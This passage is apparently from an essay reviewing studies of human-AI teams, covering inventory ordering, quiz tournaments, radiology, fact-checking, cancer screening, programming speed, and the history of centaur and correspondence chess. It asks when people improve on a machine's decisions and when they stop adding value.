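Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, measured all three in a classroom experiment with 69 people. Participants decided how many units of a product to order each period, using real sales data from the clothing retailer H&M. Unsold units cost money to store, and sales missed for lack of stock could not be made up later. The score was the profit divided by the profit from meeting all demand with nothing left over.

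Participants got advice from a standard ordering formula and a language model. The formula estimated demand from past sales and recommended ordering enough to reach a target. The language model was given the formula's recommendation, the product description and the date, and suggested an order with reasons.

| Who decided | Score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person, advised by the formula | 0.466 |
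| Language model, advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| Language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person, advised by the formula and the language model | 0.534 |

Baek and colleagues, who averaged the results slightly differently, reported 0.484 for the better single method and a gain of about 10% over it for the team. The "person alone" in this comparison still had the formula's advice, an arrangement many companies already use.

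People helped mainly by reacting to changes. Their orders differed most from the language model's suggestions just after a jump in demand. For a blazer, they ordered less than the model suggested in summer and more as autumn approached. They also noticed when deliveries had gone missing. If the formula's target is 300 units in stock or on the way, and a shop has 50 on its shelves and 200 in an order that will never arrive, the formula orders only 50 more when the shop needs 250. The language model sometimes detected such losses and sometimes followed the formula.

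In this task, people often adapted faster than the language model. Part of the reason may be the software around the model, which started afresh each period with only the notes it had saved. The table also suggests that occasional human guidance adds little, since teams whose participants could give guidance only every four periods did no better than the language model alone.

An average gain like this can arise without anyone benefiting from teamwork. Suppose half the people would score 40 alone, half would score 60, and the machine would score 50. If the weaker half copy the machine and the stronger half ignore it, the teams average 55, which beats both the average person and the machine. But no team scores higher than the better of its two members would alone.

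Baek and colleagues compared groups because they could not test each person both with and without the language model on the same product. For example, suppose 70% of people would score at most 50 by using the better of their own judgement and the model's, but only 40% of people in teams score at most 50. Teamwork must then have raised the scores of at least 30% of people. By this method, at least 30%, 36% and 60% of participants gained from teamwork on the three products. But the average gain was clearly above zero on only one product, and it was slightly negative on another.

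The machine could also have been stronger. The researchers used lightweight models such as Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In a larger test without people, letting the language model forecast demand and the formula calculate the order worked better when deliveries took a fixed time. They did not run that version on the three products in the classroom.

### Quiz players and their AI teammates

The gain was larger in a quiz tournament that Gor, Sung and colleagues organised for 23 experienced players (*AI, Take the Wheel*, 2026). Over 24 matches, each team of up to three players worked with two AI agents from a pool of 16, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On one type of question, the players first agreed on an answer, then saw each agent's answer, confidence and explanation before giving a final answer.

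The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and an agent picked at random was right 59.4% of the time. The teams scored 81.7%, while someone who always knew which of the two agents to believe would have scored 77.6%.

The players' own knowledge explains only a small part of this. At least one player or agent had the right answer on 81.2% of questions, but the players were right and both agents wrong on just 3.6% of questions. The players contributed more by choosing well between the agents. They also sometimes used the agents' suggestions to work out an answer that neither they nor the agents had given at first.

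Teams learned to choose between the agents within about two hours of play. The agents' nicknames revealed nothing about them, so players had to judge them by their results. When the agents disagreed, players picked the right one 27% of the time at the start of the tournament and 75% by the end. Decisions based on the agents' stated confidence were right only 52% of the time.

On another type of question, agents could answer on their own as soon as they were confident, and a wrong answer lost the team its chance. One question began with a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat. An agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, but the correct answer was Christ, and the players immediately silenced that agent for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams gained points by silencing agents, but 73% of the time they did so later than ideal, often after the agent had lost them points.

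Gor and colleagues also found that when one agent shared a player's wrong answer, the player failed to adopt the other agent's right answer about 61% of the time.

The tournament shows what people can contribute, but it probably exaggerates how often they can. The writers designed the questions so that each side's strengths would make up for the other's gaps. The comparison with a random agent also favors the teams, because the agents' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. A user who could identify the best agent and always copy it might have come within a couple of points of the teams.

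### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from Stanford's hospital system. They saw the X-ray alone or with an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. Five experienced chest specialists supplied the reference answers, so the results measure agreement with experts rather than with a confirmed diagnosis.

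The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average, even though their own estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. They became more accurate when the AI confidently predicted that a disease was absent and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain, and these effects cancelled out. They also took 4% longer per patient.

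To find out what went wrong, the researchers fitted a model of how radiologists combine their own estimate with the AI's:

log-odds of final estimate = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds of own estimate.

Someone who combined the AI's estimate with their own perfectly would have b = d = 1, and would count as evidence only what the AI added to what they already knew. The radiologists had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the AI far too little weight. The model also fitted best on the assumption that they treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, even though both came largely from the same X-ray.

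Suppose one patient in ten has a disease, and a faint shadow on the X-ray raises the chance to 30%. The radiologist and the AI both see the shadow and estimate 30%. The right combined estimate is still 30%, because both estimates rest on the same shadow. A radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence would arrive at 62% by giving it full weight, but only 38% by giving it a weight of 0.26. Giving the AI too little weight therefore reduces the error from counting the shadow twice, and telling this radiologist to trust the AI more would make the estimate worse.

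An ideal combination of the AI's estimates and the radiologists' would have scored 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Since the radiologists could not achieve that combination, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that it is usually better to assign each patient to either the AI or an unaided radiologist. For one lung condition, if missing it is harmful enough, radiologists should take part in about half the cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's estimate.

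Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced an AI program for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the cases the program flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. Individuals differed widely, and some rejected half of the flagged cases.

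This is one of the few measurements of adaptation at work over years, but radiologists can agree with a program more often without becoming more accurate. These radiologists may have learned that the program was usually right, or they may have become less careful. Each was also reading nearly twice as many scans a month. Patient mortality did not change, which makes a large loss of accuracy less likely, but mortality is too coarse a measure to reveal a small one.

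### Fact-checkers who trust themselves too much

In the radiology experiment, the AI's estimates helped in some cases and hurt in others. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) develops a rule for telling such cases apart and tests it on fact-checking. Members of the public judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They could look things up, earned money for right answers and saw the correct answer after every statement.

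The researchers first calibrated GPT-4o's estimates. If x is the calibrated chance that a statement is true, the AI's own verdict is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The researchers then measured V(x), the share of statements that people judged correctly after seeing the estimate x. Their rule is:

- let the AI decide if the larger of x and 1 − x exceeds V(x);
- otherwise let the person decide, and show them x.

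The data for the rule came from 1,501 people who judged 30 statements each. When the AI put the chance that a statement was true at 50%, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. When it put the chance at 24%, they were right about 73% of the time, although always answering "false" would have been right 76% of the time. The rule gave people the statements with estimates between 33% and 69% and left the rest to the AI. The researchers then tested several arrangements with about 2,000 other people.

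| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI on confident cases, people without its estimate on the rest | 74.7% |
| AI on confident cases, people with its estimate on the rest | 74.9% |

People who saw the AI's estimate for every statement did better than unaided people but slightly worse than the AI alone. Dividing the statements between people and the AI worked better than either alone, and almost all of that gain remained when people could not see the AI's estimate. The synergy came from a rule for dividing the work, so people did not have to work out when to trust the AI.

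People got the answer to every statement within moments, so lack of feedback cannot explain why they failed to match the AI. Agarwal and colleagues found that practice made people faster but hardly changed their accuracy. This gives less reason to hope that feedback alone will produce synergy, although 30 or 40 statements may be too few to learn from.

Most of the problem was overconfidence. Of the statements that people in the first group called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that people would gain 1.7 percentage points if they correctly judged the reliability of their own information, but only 0.1 points if they correctly judged the AI's. People also made less effort when the AI gave a confident rating, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 50%. This did little harm to the quality of their own information,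 except on statements that the AI confidently called false.

The radiologists had the opposite problem. They judged their own evidence fairly well but gave too little weight to the AI's. Moehring suggested in an interview that radiologists learn how far to trust their own readings because they make so many (Krass, 2025, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*). If so, long experience of a task does not automatically teach someone how to use a machine for it. The remedy would also depend on the user, since amateurs may need evidence of their own mistakes and professionals may need evidence of the machine's successes.

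### Cancer screening without a machine-only group

A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI support. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though that difference could be due to chance.

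This is better evidence of augmentation than most laboratory experiments provide, because the trial was large and the patients were real. Interim results had also shown that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, so the better detection did not come from extra human work.

But the trial had no group in which the AI read the scans alone. If the AI alone would have found 75% of cancers with the same number of false alarms, the team had synergy, but if it would have found 85%, the radiologists made the result worse. The trial gives a hospital good reason to add the AI to screening, but it doesn't show whether the hospital still needs radiologists to read the scans.

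### Hard diagnoses without a team

Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* describes a test of MAI-DxO, a system that combines AI models into a virtual panel of doctors that asks questions, orders tests and settles on a diagnosis. The system correctly diagnosed 85% of 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while 21 British and American doctors averaged 19.9%, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. The comparison was rather unfair because the doctors were generalists and could not use search engines or textbooks, or consult colleagues.

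The test did not include doctors working with the AI, so it does not directly show how teams would perform, but its results allow a rough calculation of how well a team would have to do. If the doctor's and the AI's errors were independent, exactly one of them would be right in about 71% of cases. To beat the AI alone, the doctor would have to choose the right diagnosis in about 96% of those cases. Even a doctor who always chose correctly would reach only 88% accuracy overall, unless the two together found diagnoses that neither had made alone. Doctors who could use their books could choose correctly less often and still beat the AI, since they would probably be right more often by themselves.

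A physician who sees the AI's suggestion could order another test to check it instead of relying on the evidence already available, which might make the target easier to reach. A study of such teams would have to count the cost of the extra tests, since an unaided AI could order more tests too.

### Programmers with AI tools

The research group METR measured speed instead of accuracy. In early 2025, it had 16 experienced open-source developers work on 246 real tasks from their own projects, and it randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

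On this measure, AI did not even augment the developers. But the trial did not test AI alone on the same tasks, so it cannot show whether AI alone would have done better than the developers alone. Even an AI that cannot finish a task by itself can slow down the person who has to fix its attempts.

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools. *AI made developers slower then December happened*, a blog post about the follow-up, reports that the raw figures showed an 18% speed-up for developers who had taken part before and 4% for new recruits. The returning developers may have learned to use AI better, but the estimates are very uncertain and the tools had also improved, so the figures don't show how much of the speed-up came from human learning and how much from better tools.

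The follow-up had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. Many developers now ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that some developers declined to take part, or withheld tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work, so the true gain was probably larger than the raw figures. METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable, and there is still no good experimental estimate of how much developers gain from AI.

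### When the machine pulls ahead

In the pooled one-session experiments, teams usually did worse than the machine alone when the machine was better than the person alone. The same was true of the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed. If AI's lead over people grows, teams should therefore do worse than the machine alone on more professional tasks.

The fact-checking study offers a way to estimate this. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues kept their measurements of how people respond to each estimate but replaced GPT-4o's estimates with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model that could search the web.

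| AI | AI alone | People decide everything, with its estimate | Best division of the work | Share left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With GPT-4o, people who made every decision would roughly match the AI. With the newer model, they would do better than before but fall more than 3 points behind the AI. Dividing the work would still help, but the gain would shrink from more than 2 points to less than half a point. The newer model may be even further ahead than the table shows, because Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of its apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous reference answers.

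This is a prediction, since no one has repeated the experiment with the new model. It assumes that people would treat a 90% estimate from GPT-5.6 Sol exactly as they treated one from GPT-4o. People who had learned how good the new model was might copy it more often and lose less.

A better machine can also give people less reason to check its work. In a discussion summarised in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Gérard Cachon, a professor of operations at the Wharton School, argued that firms have to pay more to motivate careful inspection as errors become rarer. If a worker wants $1 for the effort of each check and earns a bonus only for finding an error, the bonus must be at least $10 when one output in ten is wrong and at least $100 when one in a hundred is. Eventually the bonuses may cost the firm more than the errors.

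However, people can still improve on a machine that is more accurate than they are. The quiz agents were on average 17 points more accurate than the players, yet the teams comfortably beat the agents. The players succeeded because the agents often disagreed with each other and the players learned which to believe. Knowing which agent to believe is less useful when the best agent is right nearly every time, or when all the agents make the same mistakes.

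The stock managers' advantage may not last either. Baek and colleagues found that people improved on the language model through the same kinds of reasoning that the model used to improve on the formula, such as detecting a shift in demand or accounting for the season. A stronger model, or the same one with a fuller record of past periods, might detect more of the missing deliveries without help. But the next unusual event may be one that the model doesn't account for and its designers haven't anticipated.

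People have a more secure role when they have information that the machine never receives. In the radiology experiment, radiologists made about 4% fewer errors when they had the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. Agarwal and colleagues explain that privacy law and practical obstacles make clinical histories hard to obtain for training an AI. A hospital that overcame these obstacles could give its AI the same records its doctors read, so this role also depends partly on how the hospital arranges its data.

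Moehring suggested to Krass that developers could also train an AI to complement the person by concentrating on information the person is not already using. None of these studies tested such an AI. It might be less accurate by itself, but a radiologist would then be right to treat its estimate as independent evidence.

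## Chess and Go: decades of records

Chess has results from before programs overtook people until long after, under the same rules and on roughly the same scale, whereas studies of radiologists or fact-checkers usually test one machine at one moment. On the chess scale, called the Elo rating, a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76%, counting a draw as half a point. The International Computer Games Association (ICGA) puts the best programs at about 1,600 in 1974, the level of a club player, and at about 3,600 half a century later. The best human players are rated around 2,850. The 750-point gap is approximate because people and programs mostly play in separate pools, but ICGA considers the top programs unbeatable by humans.

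### What the human did

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. In June 1998 he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in the first *advanced chess* event. Kasparov had come up with the format, in which each player consults a program during the game. The two players had an hour each and drew the match 3–3. According to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to check for tactical mistakes.

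*Freestyle chess* allowed any kind of help, so entrants could use several programs, work in teams or let a program play alone. It began with a tournament of very fast games in August 2004, and eight larger online tournaments followed between 2005 and 2008, with $132,000 in prizes. Ozymandias (2019), a participant who wrote a short history of the game, recalls that the money attracted amateurs, who soon ended the belief that a grandmaster with a good computer would always win. Players called a person working with programs a *centaur*.

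By then the programs suggested most of the moves and the human player chose among them. The winner of the fifth tournament, in 2007, was a Danish mathematician with a modest rating of 2163. In one game his program evaluated the position as a draw. He knew it misjudged endings with only kings and pawns when they were still several moves away, so he searched for such an ending himself, found one he would win, and hoped his opponent would play into it, which the opponent did. In the terms of the earlier experiments, the mathematician had a good mental model of his machine.

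Some players compared several programs. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) describes a player who trusted his programs' evaluation of a position as drawn and missed a winning queen move. His opponent was running another program, Komodo, on the same position and saw it find the move within three and a half minutes. When Nickel tested the position later, the popular program Houdini took 80 minutes to find the move.

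Preparing openings was the last job left to the human players. A program that has three minutes for a move during a game can analyze a position all night beforehand, so a prepared player starts with the results of hours of analysis. In the final of the 2007 tournament, the Danish player gave up a rook for a bishop in a position he had studied beforehand. His opponents spent 20 minutes on one of their replies, while he still had his full hour. Players could also prepare to exploit an opponent's habits. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* describes how the runner-up of a 2014 tournament saw another player beat a program playing alone, and prepared the same opening because programs are predictable.

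### The amateurs who won in 2005

In the best-known story about centaurs, as told in *Why Computers Didn't Ruin Chess (And Why They Might Yet)*, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won the first of the eight large tournaments because of their superior "process". Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer alone.

Reports from the time confirm the main facts. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives the winners' ratings as 1685 and 1398. In the final they beat Vladimir Dobrov, a 14-year-old grandmaster working with a colleague rated above 2600. Some people suspected Kasparov of secretly helping the winners, which he denied.

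But the winners, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, were much more expert than their ratings suggest. In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), they list their main strengths as opening preparation and a detailed knowledge of how each program judged different positions. They won the final with one win and three draws. Before the game they won, Stephen had played hundreds of games with the same opening on a server where programs play each other. The game followed his preparation for 17 moves, and the pair gained two minutes on the clock while Dobrov used up his time. Later they rejected a move that almost every program preferred, because they thought another would force Dobrov to weaken his position.

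The result is also weaker evidence about computers playing alone than Kasparov's conclusion suggests. The last four entrants were all people using programs, so the final compared two human-machine teams. *Freestyle Chess Tournament*, a forum post from the time, reports that two entries using Hydra, a purpose-built chess computer, were eliminated early, along with every other program that lacked strong human help. That is some evidence for human-machine teams, but from only a few games. An entrant using Hydra won the next tournament, in 2006.

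The story is better evidence of what people can achieve by practicing with particular programs. Cramton and Stephen could easily repeat their practice and see the results quickly, which participants in most one-session experiments cannot do.

### When the human stopped helping

Accounts of when this advantage ended differ by several years. Branwen writes that from around 2007 victories increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Coey (2026) writes that the best human players with AI beat both people alone and programs alone from 2005 until around 2014, but gives no evidence for these dates.

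The records from 2005 to 2008 favour the centaurs. Nickel, who directed later freestyle tournaments, says they did better than programs alone, though the programs had some spectacular successes. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Ken Regan used Stockfish 4, a program from 2013, to check the moves in 850 freestyle performances and about as many by computers playing alone in the same years. The freestyle entrants produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choices. They did slightly worse on average error size, but the best computer results on that measure came from a series of matches with more thinking time.

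The clearest later evidence comes from the Freestyle Battle of 2014, in which 30 entrants each had 90 minutes plus 15 seconds per move. Before each round, they chose whether to play as a centaur or let a program play alone. After 18 of the 29 rounds, Nickel counted 96 games between centaurs and programs.

| Centaur's colour | Games | Centaur won | Draw | Program won | Centaur's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
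| White | 54 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
| Black | 42 | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |
| Both | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |

White has a small advantage from moving first. With equal numbers of games in each colour, the centaurs would have scored about 54%, a lead of roughly 30 Elo points. Even that lead is uncertain, because two equal sides would split 37 decisive games at least this unevenly by chance about one time in ten. The centaurs tied with a private program that ran on powerful hardware, with four wins each and 22 draws.

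Nickel concluded from the difference between results with White and Black that the centaurs' advantage lay mainly in openings. But the programs that played alone also used openings that people had prepared. The comparison therefore mostly measures what a person added during the game and underestimates the total human contribution.

In *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, a grandmaster's account of his experiment that July, Naroditsky (2014) puts Rybka 3, from 2008, at about 3050 and Stockfish 5, from 2014, at 3290. If programs gained 240 points in six years, or 40 a year, a centaur's 30-point lead was equal to about nine months of progress. A centaur who kept the same program for longer than that would have been better off letting a new one play alone.

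Daniel Naroditsky played four games with the help of Rybka against Stockfish alone, losing three and drawing one. A program 240 points weaker than its opponent should score about 0.8 points from four games, so his half point gives no sign that he improved on Rybka. By his own account, he trusted Rybka too much at some points and too little at others. In the first game he blindly played a losing move that Rybka suggested, then lost faith in the program and rejected a good one. In the second he was tired and copied a move that Rybka had only briefly ranked first, which ruined a position he could probably have drawn. His own judgment helped in the fourth game, where he played his favourite opening although Rybka rated it poorly, steered the game into a blocked position of the kind that programs misjudged, and drew, but this did not make up for the other three games.

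People also made errors that had nothing to do with chess judgement. In *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, Molina (2014), a participant in the Freestyle Battle, lists 15 games with serious mistakes or mishaps, out of 435 in the tournament. The mistake clearly changed the result in five of them, and in three of those five somebody had entered the wrong move. This fits Branwen's description, but it happened seven years after the date he gives, when centaurs were still winning more games against programs than they lost. People can therefore start to make serious mistakes long before the harm outweighs what they contribute.

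In the next major freestyle tournament, in 2017, a program finished first and the best centaur came third. That year Kasparov said a centaur with the right operator could still beat the best machines. One tournament can't settle the matter, and sponsors paid for few others, but the results as a whole suggest that in games of about 90 minutes the human contribution was clearly useful until 2008, small and doubtful by 2014, and no longer visible by 2017.

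The date when people stopped adding anything to the machine's play also depends on how long a game lasts. Capitalist Imperialist Pig's *Rise of the Machines....Again* (2013) quotes the economist Tyler Cowen as saying in November 2013 that people had added nothing for some time to games lasting 30 or 60 seconds. Some commentators thought the same was now true of 90-minute games, but not of games played at a day per move.

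A program can now do even the job of choosing between programs. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) describes work by Tom Zahavy and colleagues, who combined up to ten versions of DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero with different styles of play. The combined system switched to another approach when one got stuck, and it played better than AlphaZero alone.

### Days per move

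In 90-minute games, people could lose by being slow as well as wrong. Nickel points out that a centaur spends time operating the programs, while a program on its own calculates without interruption, even during the opponent's turn. Correspondence chess removes most of this handicap. In the 32nd world championship final, which ran from June 2020 to October 2022, players had 50 days for every 10 moves and could use any program.

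If slowness were the person's only weakness, skilled players should have kept their advantage in correspondence chess, and they did keep it for longer than in faster games. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes two games that Jon Edwards won by finding moves that the programs of the time had missed. In one, a specialist book and the programs favoured castling, which won a pawn but led to an endgame that the opponent could always draw. Edwards instead found a rook move that led to a different endgame, which he won. He played the other game in 2017, when centaurs had little or no advantage left in faster games. His opponents also had access to programs, so in both games he added something to what the programs provided.

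But wins have almost disappeared. The table uses results of world championship finals from CCLA, the Correspondence Chess League of America.

| Final | Years | Games | Games with a winner | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–53 | 85 | 63 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–84 | 120 | 68 | 43% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 136 | 62 | 54% |
| 22nd | 2007–10 | 136 | 56 | 59% |
| 26th | 2010–15 | 136 | 24 | 82% |
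| 30th | 2017–19 | 136 | 9 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 136 | 17 | 88% |

The fall in the last row is misleading because one player lost 13 of the 17 games that had a winner, according to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*. Without his games, 116 of the remaining 120 were draws, or 97%. Nickel (2025) reports in *Not all draws are the same* that by November 2025, around 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments were draws. He was about to run a tournament to test a new scoring system that distinguishes between draws.

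Edwards won the 32nd final with two wins, one of them due to a clerical error, and 14 draws. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), he nevertheless insists that the best computer did not simply win, because a person had conceived his new moves and long-term plans and a computer had only checked them. One of his draws shows how hard it had become to turn such plans into wins. He spent 37 moves getting his opponent to advance one pawn. He believed he could force it one square further, but this would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules then allow a draw, so he tried something else and the game was drawn.

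A draw rate near 100% does not prove that the person contributes nothing. Chess seems to end in a draw when neither side makes a serious mistake, so a better player may have no way to show it. The finals also include no programs playing alone for comparison. Most likely, a good program alone would also draw nearly all these games, and the person neither helps nor does much harm. In a forum discussion of the next final, *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023), one commenter would not have been surprised if the only win came from a player miscopying a move.

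Correspondence chess helps separate the effects of speed from those of skill. Extra time probably preserved the human advantage for a few more years, which supports the argument that slowness hurts a team. But the advantage eventually disappeared even with the extra time, because the programs left hardly any errors for people to correct.

### Learning from programs that no one can beat

People can also learn from a machine without working alongside it. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to generate 58 billion alternative game patterns, about 10,000 for every real move. They then compared the chance of winning after the player's move with the chance after the program's move.

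Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played more moves that were absent from earlier records, and these moves became more strongly associated with good decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore.

This is unusually strong evidence that experts can learn from AI, because it covers a whole profession over seven decades. But comparing two periods cannot rule out other causes, such as changes in how professionals train. The measure of quality also came from a program, so a player who memorised a program's opening moves would score higher without necessarily understanding them.

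Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, developed a method for extracting new chess concepts from AlphaZero, which had learned the game only by playing against itself. They selected positions that illustrated each concept and gave them to four top grandmasters, who all got better at solving them. The result suggests that people can learn some of the concepts a machine has developed beyond existing human knowledge. Because the study had only four players and used positions chosen to illustrate the concepts, it does not show how often a grandmaster would recognise the same idea in a real game.

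In both studies, people improved their own play by learning from the AI, but that does not make them useful teammates for it. At the ratings given by ICGA, a world-class player would expect to score about one point in 75 games against a top program. Gaining 100 rating points, a large improvement for a professional, would raise that to about one point in 43 games, and the player would still find almost nothing to correct in the program's play.

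The period in which people could help was probably much shorter in Go than in chess. In March 2016 Lee Sedol won one of five games against AlphaGo, but in May 2017 a newer version beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in all three games. Professional Go players had about a year to learn where the program made mistakes, while chess players had a decade or more.

### Chess and other work

Coey expects many occupations to go through a "centaur age" like that of chess, then leave it as AI takes over the remaining human tasks one by one. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity*, Kasparov cautions that any game involves only a very limited area of human intelligence.

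Chess suits machines unusually well. The rules never change, every game ends with a clear result, and a program can easily practise against itself, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go. These conditions are much weaker in medicine and law, so the number of years centaurs stayed ahead in chess is a poor guide to how long doctors or lawyers will stay ahead.

The same features also helped people. Freestyle players could test a new program in hundreds of games and see the result of each one. They kept up with a succession of new programs, and the best players learned where each one went wrong. The end of centaur chess therefore suggests that even fast learners stop being useful when the machine makes too few mistakes. This could happen in any work where the machine has all the relevant information and its errors become rare enough. The end of centaur chess is only weak evidence that people adapt too slowly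 to new versions of a machine.

In most work, however, the person knows things that the machine does not, like the clinical histories in the radiology experiment. A chess position contains nearly everything that matters, but people still often contributed knowledge from outside it. Cramton and Stephen chose their moves partly because they knew which openings Dobrov usually played, and Edwards chose one opening because his opponent had previously handled it badly. Such knowledge lost its value once every opponent had a program good enough to handle surprises, whereas a doctor who knows a patient's history has no opponent to counter that knowledge.

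The rules of chess also define what counts as success. In cancer screening, someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept to catch one more cancer. A program that reads scans more accurately can change that trade-off, but its accuracy doesn't determine how many false alarms a hospital should accept.
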